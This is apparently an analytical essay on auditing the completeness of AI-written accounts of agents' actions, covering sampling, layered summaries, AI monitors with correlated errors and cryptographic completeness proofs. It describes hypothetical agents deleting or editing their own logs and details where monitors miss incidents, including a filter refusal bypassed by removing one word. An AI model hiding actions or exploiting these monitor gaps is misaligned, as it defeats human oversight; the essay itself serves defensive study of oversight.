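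For example, a bank statement lists 200 payments that a company's agents made in a month. The checker looks for all 200 in the record and finds 196, so record coverage for payments is 98%. An agent deleted the other four, so even reading the agents' entire log would not reveal them. Of the 196 recorded payments, 20 were outside the agents' task, and the account mentions 18 of these, so completeness for payments is 90%. At five minutes each, the 200 checks take about 17 hours.

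The bank statement is useful despite being small because the agents can't edit it and the AI that wrote the account didn't choose what went into it. A second log with a million entries would add little if the agents could edit that one too, or if both logs passed through the same collection software. One fault in that software could delete the same hour from both logs, and they would still agree. Once a source is independent, more entries make the estimate more precise. The checker should get the statement directly from the bank, because the company could leave out a page.

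The result applies only to actions that leave a trace in the source. A bank statement shows payments but not deleted files, and a file of complaints shows only harm that somebody noticed and could connect to the company. The checker can't assume that the account is also 90% complete for other actions, so it makes sense to use several sources that cover different kinds of action.

Lawyers look for missing documents in a similar way. ACEDS suggests comparing what a company hands over with its regulatory filings and documents from third parties. It also suggests looking for gaps in dates and mentions of attachments that weren't included. In an agent record, the equivalent clues would be a reply to a missing message, or an hour in which a busy agent apparently did nothing. These clues can be useful where no outside source exists, but an agent that edited its log carefully would leave few of them.

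### Counting missing records as the worst case

Tracing can show that records are missing but not what they contained. Election auditors have a strict way of handling missing records. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of leading to a full hand count. Officials draw the ballots using a *manifest*, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each.

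The manifest may list more ballots than exist. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, give the example of a draw that selects the 142nd ballot in a group that turns out to hold only 140. They treat the missing ballot as if it existed and showed whatever would most undermine the reported result. The manifest may also list too few ballots. If it lists 22,371 but as many as 24,000 people could have voted, officials draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as another missing ballot.

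Bañuelos and Stark prove that officials need to assume the worst only about the ballots that the audit draws and can't find, rather than assume that all 1,629 unlisted ballots went to the loser. *MERGE* (2024) uses the same rule in a design for remote voting, where the post may delay or lose paper ballots.

The rule requires an upper limit on the true number of ballots, taken from a source other than the manifest. Signatures in the polling books are a good source, while the number of registered voters gives only a weak limit. Without any limit the method doesn't help, and Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could.

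For agents, the limit could come from a cloud provider's bill. Suppose the record holds a million actions but the bill shows that the agents may have taken up to 1,010,000. The checker draws numbers from 1 to 1,010,000 and counts every number above a million as an incident. A sample of 299 will contain about three such numbers on average, so it can no longer support the claim that fewer than 1% of actions were incidents. Supporting a claim of fewer than 2% would take about 700 checks if seven of them fell on missing actions, compared with 149 for a complete record if none found an incident.

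Missing actions can affect completeness much more than the rate. If all 10,000 missing actions were incidents, the account would have reported only 90 of 10,100 incidents, or less than 1%. Even ten missing actions could reduce completeness from 90% to 82%. Bañuelos and Stark say that when missing ballots could change who won, officials should investigate and check the whole manifest by hand. When checking agents, very few missing actions would be enough to put the result in doubt, and recovering the lost logs would then help more than drawing a larger sample.

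## What does drilling down through layered summaries establish?

The estimates so far assume that an AI writes the account directly from the record, but in practice it has to condense a large record in layers. *Drill-down* means tracing a line in the account back through those layers, first to more detailed summaries and then to the actions. This makes a stated claim quick to check even in a huge record, but it is much less useful for finding omissions.

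### Building the layers and reading back down

In the running example, the AI could write the account in three steps:

1. It divides the million actions into groups of 100 and summarises each group, which gives 10,000 first-level summaries.
2. It divides those into groups of 100 and summarises each group again, which gives 100 second-level summaries.
3. It condenses the 100 second-level summaries into the account.

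Each new summary links to the passages it is based on. To check one claim, a person follows the links to a second-level summary, then a first-level summary, then an action. These three readings take 15 minutes.

Checking everything along one path takes longer. The checker compares the account with all 100 second-level summaries, picks one of those and compares it with its 100 first-level summaries, then picks one of those and compares it with its 100 actions. That makes 300 readings, or 25 hours at five minutes each. For groups of b items and a record of N actions,

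readings for one path = b × log_b(N)

where log_b(N) is the number of summarising steps. A record a hundred times as large needs only one more step, so the path grows from 300 readings to 400.

Comparing every summary with everything directly beneath it requires reading each action and each lower summary once. That is 1,000,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 1,010,100 readings, or about 42 years. The total is about 1% more than reading the record alone, and it grows in proportion to the record. Layered summaries therefore save time only if the checker leaves most of them unchecked.

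### How losses multiply

If each step keeps any given incident with probability q, the chance that the incident is in the account after k steps is q^k. With three steps, about 94% of incidents reach the account if q is 0.98, and about 73% if q is 0.90. Three steps that each keep about 96.5% of incidents would produce the 90% completeness in the running example.

Smaller groups make a path shorter but add steps, and each step is another chance to lose an incident.

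| Group size | Steps | Readings for one path | Readings for a full check | Incidents in the account if q = 0.98 | Incidents in the account if q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 1,111,110 | 89% | 53% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 1,010,100 | 94% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 | 96% | 81% |

The table probably makes large groups look better than they are, because it assumes that condensing 1,000 items loses no more than condensing ten. In *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems answer questions about a simulated year of conversations. With the stronger of two models, a system that searched the original text answered 46% of the open-ended questions correctly. One that stored summaries at 62% of the original length answered 40% correctly, and one that stored short facts at 35% of the length answered 20%. The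 systems differed in other ways too, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

Giving every incident the same q is also unrealistic. Suppose 80 of the 100 incidents are obvious and always survive, while the other 20 are subtle and each have a 50% chance of surviving each step. The first step keeps 90 incidents on average, which looks like a q of 0.90. After three steps, the account contains 82 or 83 incidents on average, more than the 73 the formula predicts, but including only two or three of the subtle ones.

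Whether a detail survives summarizing can depend heavily on its type. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) applied a compression rule to the logs of 876 runs by coding agents. The rule kept 6% of about 235,000 lines of search results but lost only three of 9,444 edit commands, all from one run that was writing scripts to a scratch directory. A log compressed this way would almost certainly still show that an agent changed a payroll file, but it might not show that an agent found salaries in a search.

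No later step can repair an earlier loss. *ConCise* (2026), which deals with AI systems that search documents over several rounds, bases this point on a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. Let H be the full history, S a summary made only from H, and A the answer that someone wants. Then

I(S; A) ≤ I(H; A)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary may keep everything relevant, but it can't reveal more about A than the text it was made from.

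To avoid losing facts repeatedly, *ConCise* adds each new conclusion to a list and never rewrites the old ones. An AI that summarises agents' work could likewise copy each incident word for word from the first-level summaries into the account. Only the first step could then lose an incident, and with a q of 0.90 the account would contain 90 of the 100 instead of 73. A list of 100 incidents is short enough to read, though false alarms would lengthen it.

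### OpenAI's book summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, which were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words. At the time, language models could take in only a page or two of text at once, so the model built its summaries in layers. It summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries until one was left, making the text five to ten times shorter at each step.

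Wu and colleagues used layered summaries so that people could supervise a task that takes too long to check directly. The human trainers mostly wrote or compared summaries for a single step, which didn't require reading the book. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much for each piece of training data. Wu and colleagues also point out that a person with access to all the layers can trace an isolated fact back to the original text.

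The trainers judged each summary only against its direct input, so they could approve a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier summary's mistakes. For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than those from any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up from layer to layer. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and on average the model's summaries were far worse than human-written ones.

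In one error, the model summarised a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand as a proposal of marriage. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only that passage. A checker who compared this summary with a higher one would find that they agreed. Even reading the original passage might not reveal the mistake, because the explanation is elsewhere in the chapter. Someone who drills down to a single agent action may likewise have to read the actions around it.

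Wu and colleagues also describe a kind of loss that no single step causes. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the top-level summary never mentions the resentment. An account would leave out the agents that copied the staff directory one phone number at a time for the same reason, unless the AI grouped actions by the file they changed.

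The choice of groups matters even without such a pattern. Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries between passages changed the summaries considerably. A checker could therefore have the AI write two accounts with different groupings and compare their lists of incidents. An incident that appears in only one list has been left out of the other, but both accounts could miss incidents the AI doesn't recognise.

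### Where the links lead

A supporting link has to start from the claim it supports. If a first-level summary leaves out that an agent opened a payroll file, the summaries above it won't mention the file either, so no summary will have a sentence that could link to it.

A system can also link each summary to everything beneath it, including what the summary omits. The checker can then reach the payroll action, but has no reason to open that group rather than one of the other 9,999. *Atlas* (2026), a tool for exploring long runs by research agents, collapses neighbouring approaches that the agent ruled out into a single tile in its overview. Users can zoom in to see each approach and the recorded reason for dropping it. The tile gives them a small hint that there is something to open, which a prose summary may not do.

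Some links from a summary lead to evidence of what an agent was told to do, not what it did. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from AISI that divides a long agent run into labelled phases and links each label to the part of the transcript behind it. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on a research task in which agents produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to 79 sub-agents. The tool labels a sub-agent by the instructions it received, and they warn that these may differ from what it did. A checker who follows the label to the instructions still has to open the sub-agent's own activity to learn whether it followed them.

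Choosing a path at random avoids relying on the AI's links, but the chance of finding an omission depends on the step in which the AI omitted the incident. If that was the last step, a checker will find the omission on any path, because every path begins by comparing the account with all 100 second-level summaries. If it was the second step, the path has to go through one particular second-level summary out of 100, a 1% chance. If it was the first step, the path has to end at one particular first-level summary out of 10,000, a 0.01% chance.

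### How Anthropic monitors computer use

Anthropic built a system with two layers of summaries to look for misuse of the computer-use feature it launched in October 2024. The first layer summarises single interactions, and the second combines those summaries into a report, usually on one user. Sumers and colleagues also had the model assign a level of harm, which helps decide which cases people review. The model was given a list of harmful behaviours and told to flag others too. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

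The ratings mentioned earlier (96% of summaries sufficiently accurate, 98% sufficiently complete) apply only to the first layer. Raters chose between "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No", and "Mostly" counted as sufficient, so a summary with a minor gap still passed. The 98% can't serve as q in the loss formula because it is a share of summaries, not of incidents.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second layer is harder to assess, because its reports contain more abstract inferences about patterns. They checked these reports while using them. A reviewer read the report first and, if it seemed to show a violation, then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable but give no figure.

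This procedure tests the system's alarms well. For example, the random sample could reveal that the cited interactions were atypical. But when a report left out a violation and looked harmless, the reviewer had no reason to read further. To estimate how often reports left out violations, reviewers would also have had to read interactions behind a random selection of harmless-looking reports.

Anthropic has since used the method more widely. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) adds potentially harmful hacking to its uses, and says it helps reveal misuse that is visible only in aggregate, such as automated influence campaigns. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic describes a related system for its own employees' use of Claude Code:

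1. An AI supervisor reviews at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and looks at the earlier actions in the same run as well. It raises about 10,000 flags a week.
2. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm.
3. A summarising tool condenses the remaining transcripts in layers.
4. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

In Anthropic's tests with artificial attacks, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks and nearly all of 83 others. Anthropic had not tested the filter and published no comparable figure for the summaries. If the filter and the summaries each kept 95% of real incidents, about 82% of the subtle attacks that the supervisor reviewed would reach the researcher's summaries.

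The 20 transcripts are about 0.2% of the weekly flags. If the September 2026 counts given earlier are comparable, the share that people read had fallen to 0.05% by then. A newer risk report came out in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so parts of the February system may have changed.

### Does the first step lose more than the last?

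A checker would like to know which layer has the most errors. Recent studies report error rates for single layers or for related tasks, but not how often incidents are lost from an agent record.

Even one layer of summaries can have many errors. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), people marked the errors in 192 summaries of dialogues. About 30% of the summaries left out a turn they should have included, and 70% contained at least one invented or distorted statement. *NextMe-800* (2026) reports better results for the lowest of five layers of descriptions, which an AI wrote from wearable-camera video. Annotators checked 613 segments. After the researchers excluded one annotator who had missed too many planted errors, 88% of the segments had no flag. Most of the reported mistakes were small, such as confusing the left hand with the right.

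*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one of two studies that compare layers, tested how well 45 combinations of models and agent software sorted 36 to 60 scattered records into folders and subfolders. For all three types of material, the systems made more errors in the upper layer than in the lower one. With design proposals, nearly half of the outputs analysed by layer kept every proposal together but filed some under the wrong owner. These outputs would have passed a check that every record was still there. Sorting differs from summarising, but a layered account also depends on how its contents are grouped, and an action filed in the wrong group would be hard to find by drilling down.

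Zheng and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They created their simulated year by having an AI expand a yearly summary into months, weeks, days and single events. An AI reviewer then flagged contradictions with the layer above in 11% of weekly, 14% of daily and 16% of event summaries, and factual errors in 13%, 17% and 19%, respectively.

In this case the more detailed layers had more errors, which seems to contradict Ou and colleagues. But the AI wrote those layers last, so errors also increased with distance from the original text. In an account built from the bottom up, the top layer is furthest from the original. More detail also leaves more room for mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether distance or detail explains the pattern. People later corrected the text and rechecked 20 random summaries per layer. All passed, but 20 clean checks rule out only error rates above about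 14%.

### Choosing what to open with 250 hours

Suppose a checker has time for 3,000 readings, recognises every incident, and looks each one up in both the account and the summary being checked. The table compares four ways to use those readings in two cases. In the first case, the AI lost four of the ten omitted incidents in the first step and three in each later step. In the second, it lost all ten in the first step.

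| Plan | Omissions found on average if losses are spread out | Omissions found on average if all ten are lost in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the links from all 200 claims | 0 | 0 |
| Follow 14 random branches to the bottom | 3.4 | 0.01 |
| Check the account and 29 random second-level summaries in full | 3.9 | 0 |
| Check 30 random first-level summaries in full | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Following the links takes only about 600 readings and is the right way to check the claims about single incidents. But the AI chose which actions to cite, so following the links doesn't show how typical those actions are.

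Checking random branches tests every layer, but only lightly. All branches share the first 100 readings, and each one adds 200 more. Even if the 14 second-level summaries on these branches are all faultless, up to about a fifth of all summaries at that level could still be faulty, and the same is true of the first level. If groups vary in size, choosing a branch at random at each level also makes actions in small groups more likely to be selected than actions in large ones. The checker can avoid this by drawing an action at random from the record and reading the summaries above it.

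Fully checking randomly chosen summaries supports a firmer claim about a single layer. If 29 of the 100 second-level summaries are checked and all pass, at most about eight of the 100 could be faulty. If 30 first-level summaries are checked and all pass, up to about 10% of that layer could still be faulty, or around 1,000 summaries.

The checker can choose some summaries deliberately and others at random. Pilditch and colleagues let a second AI review labels when the first was unsure or repeated judgements disagreed, and they add random spot-checks. The spot-checks matter because an AI can be confidently wrong.

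With more time, it makes sense to finish the upper layers first. Comparing the account with all the second-level summaries, and the second-level summaries with all the first-level ones, takes 10,100 readings, or about five months. This is 1% of a full check. It would find six of the ten omissions if the losses are spread across the steps, but none if the AI lost all ten in the first step.

Planted incidents can show which case applies. Suppose the checker plants 300 and the account omits 30 of them. The checker looks for each of the 30 in the second-level summary that should contain it and then, if necessary, in the first-level one. If the losses are spread evenly across the levels, the whole check takes about 350 lookups, or 29 hours. If most of the 30 are already missing from the first-level summaries, the checker would do better to read actions than more summaries.

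## Can a second AI that reads every record replace sampling?

A random sample usually misses rare incidents because the checker never opens the actions where they occurred. An AI reader, a second AI that reads the whole record and flags possible incidents, has no sampling error, but it makes mistakes of its own. If it can't recognise some kind of incident, it will miss that kind however much it reads, whereas sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

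### A thousand false alarms

In the million-action case, a reader that detects 90% of incidents and falsely flags 0.1% of ordinary actions would flag 90 of the 100 incidents and about 1,000 of the 999,900 ordinary actions. Checking these 1,090 flags at five minutes each would take a person 91 hours, and about one flag in twelve would be real. Spending the same 91 hours on random checks would give the person about a 1% chance of catching any of the ten omitted incidents.

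The time people spend checking flags depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the AI reader raises about 10,100 flags, which take five months to check. At 0.01%, it raises 190, which take two days. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten flags, which take 50 minutes to check.

If the reader's misses are independent of the first AI's, it finds nine of the ten omissions. If it misses the same ten incidents, it finds none, and its 90 real flags are the 90 incidents already in the account. The overlap formula for two searches would then estimate 90 × 90 / 90 = 90 incidents in total, and therefore no omissions. Perfect agreement between the two AIs could mean that the account is complete or that both missed the same incidents.

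### Reading only selected actions

An AI that reads every record uses most of its computing on routine actions. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a system that uses less computing by having fixed rules choose which actions an AI reads. A rule may match a single action, such as a command containing certain words, or a sequence, such as an agent opening sensitive data and later sending something out. The AI reads each selected action along with the steps before it and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run if the AI labels one action malicious or three suspicious.

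Another AI tuned the rules and the reader's instructions over five rounds, using its failures on 80 practice runs. It kept a change only if the change raised this score:

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

The table gives the results on 149 runs of tasks that played no part in the tuning.

| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
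|---|---|---|---|
| Read every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Read selected actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Read selected actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69% fewer tokens than full reading, but its detection rate for unsafe runs was about nine percentage points lower. At these rates, reading a million actions in full would take about 5.9 billion tokens, and reading them selectively would take about 1.8 billion.

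Full reading caught ten unsafe runs that selective reading missed. In five of them, no rule selected the action that showed the run was unsafe. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by the button's number instead of its label, so the rules couldn't detect what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the AI read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. Selective reading never covers actions that no rule selects, so it makes sense to add a random sample of them. The rules also apply to one run at a time, so they wouldn't detect a thousand agents each copying one phone number.

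The reader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes gave no verdict because its provider's safety filters blocked the request, mostly on unsafe runs. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections in selective reading rest on refusals alone. If refusals are not counted, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% for selective reading and 64.2% for full reading. In one case, the filter blocked a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word ended the refusal. Treating a refusal as a flag is sensible and resembles the auditors' rule of counting an unreadable item as a deviation. But a person then has to read the run without the AI's help, and such runs are likely to be among the worst.

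### Tests with too many bad runs

Of the 149 test runs, 81 (54%) were unsafe. When unsafe runs are this common, most flags will be correct. Suppose instead that the million actions came from 20,000 runs, 100 of which (0.5%) contain an incident. The next table uses the same detection and false-alarm rates for both cases and assumes 20 minutes of review per flagged run.

| Method | Flags that were right in the test | Flags among 20,000 runs | Flags that would be right | Time to review them |
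|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every action | 89% | 2,420 | 3% | 810 hours |
| Read selected actions, after tuning | 94% | 1,240 | 6% | 410 hours |

Selective reading finds about nine fewer of the 100 bad runs but saves 400 hours of human time, which may matter more to a company than the tokens. The saving is uncertain because it depends on the difference between four and eight false alarms among 68 safe runs. On a separate set of 74 runs, the tuned system flagged 24% of the safe ones, which would mean about 4,800 false alarms here. The test set was also probably easier than real traffic, since Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that two earlier graders had agreed on.

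In real traffic, by contrast, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to IT Brief UK. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing it. Fewer than one run in 10,000 led to such an alert, so the false-alarm rate at that level must be very low, but we can't tell from this how many incidents the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. Those reports are a useful independent check, though employees may well report mainly the obvious cases.

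After a reader flags a run, someone has to find the faulty action in it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models' ability to find errors in 148 annotated logs, and the best model scored 11%. Newer models do better but still fail often. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 126 runs from Who&When, a public collection in which people had marked the decisive mistake. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 45% to 50% of the runs. All 126 runs had failed, so the models never had to decide whether there was a mistake to find.

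The faulty step is harder to find in a long run. A method called *DeFA* (2026) identifies the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs it was tested on, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. A person reviewing a long flagged run therefore can't safely read only the step the AI identifies.

High scores can also come from the way a test was built. In one of the sources that Zhao and colleagues used, the task was to find permissions that an agent didn't need. The data always listed the necessary permission first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item on each list found all 510 unneeded permissions without a false alarm. A reader that had learned such a shortcut would be no use on a real record.

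### What five readers add

A checker can use several AI readers and review anything at least one of them flags. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* with test tasks for AI agents instead of agents' logs. Five models looked for contradictions between each task's instructions, model solution, scoring program and computing environment. Human experts had separately reviewed 50 biology tasks and revised 17 of them, which gave a list of 24 known issues.

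| Reader | Known issues matched exactly | Findings to review | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 of 24 | 66 | $5.98 |
| All five models together | 20 of 24 | 383 | $14.38 |

If the five models' misses had been independent, together they would have missed about one issue. They missed four, so their misses were correlated, but using all five still helped a lot. The number of findings to review rose almost sixfold to 383, though some were duplicates. The researchers sorted the 272 findings that matched no known issue in under an hour. Some of these may be real faults, because the experts also missed some issues. For example, all five models reported that one model solution silently dropped two samples, which the expert review had not recorded.

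Reviewing every flag works better here than taking a majority vote, which would discard an incident that only one reader noticed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Nobody can tell which model to believe on an exam question without knowing the answer, but a person can look at a flagged action in an agent log and decide whether it is an incident. The checker can therefore benefit when only one reader is correct, though this also means more false alarms.

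### When models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when their companies and designs differed. A newer, more accurate AI reader may therefore be less independent of the AI that wrote the account.

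Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such agreement is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into a number of independent judges:

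effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

This divides the k judges by the design effect from cluster sampling, treating the models as one cluster. With a ρ of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Some items were ambiguous even to people, so not every "error" was a clear mistake.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a higher correlation among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

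For a second reader, the important mistakes are shared misses. If two AIs each miss a share m of the incidents and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The table uses an m of 10%, as in the running example. Its last column gives the overlap formula's estimate of how many incidents both AIs missed.

| Correlation of misses | Where a similar value was measured | Omissions the reader finds, of ten | Incidents both miss | Overlap formula's estimate |
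|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, full independence | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.07 | A frontier model and a small open one | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.39 | Kohli's nine judges | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | None, identical misses | 0 | 10 | 0 |

As the two AIs miss more of the same incidents, more omissions remain, but the estimate of how many remain falls. These correlations come from judging short texts, so they could be quite different for incidents in agent logs. The second row is also too favourable, because a small model would probably miss far more than 10% of the incidents. But even at a correlation of 0.56, the second AI finds four omissions with 91 hours of human work, far more than random checks would find in that time.

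*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring how often AI judges on a fact-checking panel accept the same false claims and, where the risk of such shared errors is high, checking the claims they accept against evidence. In an agent record, the equivalent would be to have people read unflagged actions of the kinds that AI readers are known to miss together.

### Estimating a rate from AI and human labels

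An unreliable reader can still help to estimate how common something is. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines AI labels on every item with human labels on a small random sample. The sample shows how far the AI's labels are off on average, and the method subtracts that error from the AI's overall figure:

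estimate = average AI label on all N items − average of (AI label − human label) on the n sampled items

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its agents' million actions were wasted effort. The AI labels 24% of them as wasted. A person checks 1,000 random actions and finds that the AI wrongly labelled 65 as wasted and missed 25 that were. The AI therefore overcounted by 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20%.

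The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (AI label − human label) / n + variance of AI labels / N)

With a million AI labels, the second term is negligible. The first term is small when the AI and the person usually agree. Here the margin is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Reaching 1.8 points without the AI would take about 1,810 human labels, so the AI saves roughly 67 hours of human labeling at five minutes per label.

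Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six scientific data sets by counting how many human labels they needed to establish a finding. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels with the AI's help and 449 without it. For a study of proteins the numbers were 316 and 799, and for gene activity 764 and 900. Across all six data sets, the method reduced the number of labels needed by about 15% to 60%. In every case, treating the AI's labels as correct gave an interval that did not contain the true value.

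The saving may be smaller when the AI is no better than the agents whose work it judges. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and others (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, whatever correction is used.

The interval is valid even if the AI is inaccurate, provided that the human labels are correct and the sample is random and large enough for the normal approximation behind the margin. That last condition fails for rare incidents. In the running example, the reader flags 0.109% of all actions. A random sample of 3,000 contains about three false alarms on average, and correcting for them would bring the estimate down to roughly the true rate of 0.01%. But the formula gives a margin of about 0.11 points, so the result would be compatible with more than 1,000 incidents.

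The AI widens the margin here, which would be about 0.04 points without it. Its false alarms outnumber the real incidents ten to one, so the difference between its labels and the human ones varies more than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and corrects it by giving the AI's labels less weight when they are poor. This keeps poor labels from widening the margin, but it adds no information about incidents that both the AI and the sample missed.

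Checking all 1,090 flags by hand removes the false alarms, but the ten incidents the AI reader missed are still among the 998,910 unflagged actions. To rule out missed incidents, a person would have to read all of those actions, which is the work the AI reader was meant to avoid.

### Auditors who test every transaction

Company auditors also use software to examine every transaction instead of a sample. For example, a program can try to match each of 400,000 sales invoices with a delivery note and a payment. If 2% don't match, the auditor has 8,000 exceptions to explain. Many will have innocent causes, such as a payment that covered two invoices.

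In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments to its standards on such *technology-assisted analysis*. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses criteria to select items for investigation has to consider whether those items are misstatements, indicate a failed control, point to a risk the auditor had overlooked, or contradict the original risk assessment. The auditor also has to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside, including whether the company could have changed it before handing it over.

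Checkers of AI agents could adopt both requirements. If three flagged actions come from agents with the same badly written instruction, every other agent with that instruction needs checking too, even if each of the three actions looks harmless on its own. The rule on outside information is another reason to get bank statements directly from the bank.

A matching program applies the same rule to every invoice, so unlike an AI reader it doesn't overlook cases through poor judgement. But the rule may not capture what the auditor cares about. A fraudster who invents a sale can also invent the delivery note, and the two will match. A test of the whole ledger would also miss the unrecorded steel debt.

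### Who checks the reader?

A third AI could check the second, but the third would then need checking too. Adding more AI readers doesn't solve this, because by Kohli's formula a thousand readers with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. At some point the checker needs evidence that doesn't come from another AI's judgement.

For false alarms, this takes only the 91 hours a person spends looking at every flag. For missed incidents, the checker needs examples with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share, and in one test they used 100 human-labelled examples for each new setting. A hundred random actions from an agent record would almost certainly contain no incident, so the checker would have to build the set from confirmed past incidents or planted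 ones.

When a short program can list the incidents, as it can for outside emails, a person doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the program. They can read the code and test it on a few known cases.

The people who label the trusted examples and read the code make mistakes too. The examples also have to resemble incidents that nobody has found yet, and no one can confirm in advance that they do. If someone later finds an incident that every reader missed, the checker can add it to the trusted set and have the readers go through the old records again.

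## Can the author of an account be made to prove it complete?

In all the methods so far, the checker has to search for omissions. The AI that wrote the account has already read the record, so it could spare the checker some of this work by supplying evidence of completeness that is quick to check. If the question is exact, computer scientists have ways to do this that work even when the author is dishonest. If the question needs judgement, a second AI could earn a reward for each omission it points out.

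### Database answers without gaps

Companies that own data often let another firm, called the publisher, answer customers' queries. The publisher might leave rows out of an answer, by mistake or on purpose. *Authentic Data Publication over the Internet*, by Devanbu, Gertz and colleagues, describes how a customer can detect this without trusting the publisher. The method uses a *hash*, a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

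*Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* (Pang, Jain and colleagues, 2005) shows how this works with a table of five employees, which the owner has sorted by salary.

| Position | Employee | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2,000 |
| 2 | C | 3,500 |
| 3 | D | 8,010 |
| 4 | B | 12,100 |
| 5 | E | 25,000 |

The owner then builds a *hash tree*:

1. Hash each row, which gives H1 to H5.
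2. Hash H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34.
3. Hash H12 and H34 together to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 and H5 together to get the *root*, sign it, and give it to the customers.

A customer asks for everyone who earns less than 10,000. The publisher has to send rows 1 to 3, plus row 4 and the hash H5. The customer's computer recalculates the root from these and compares it with the signed one. The publisher has to include row 4 because its salary is over the limit, which shows that no later row can qualify.

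Suppose the publisher leaves out row 2. The customer's computer needs H2 to calculate the root, and if the publisher sends that hash without the row, the customer can see that a row is missing. If the publisher puts row 3 in position 2 instead, the calculated root won't match the signed one.

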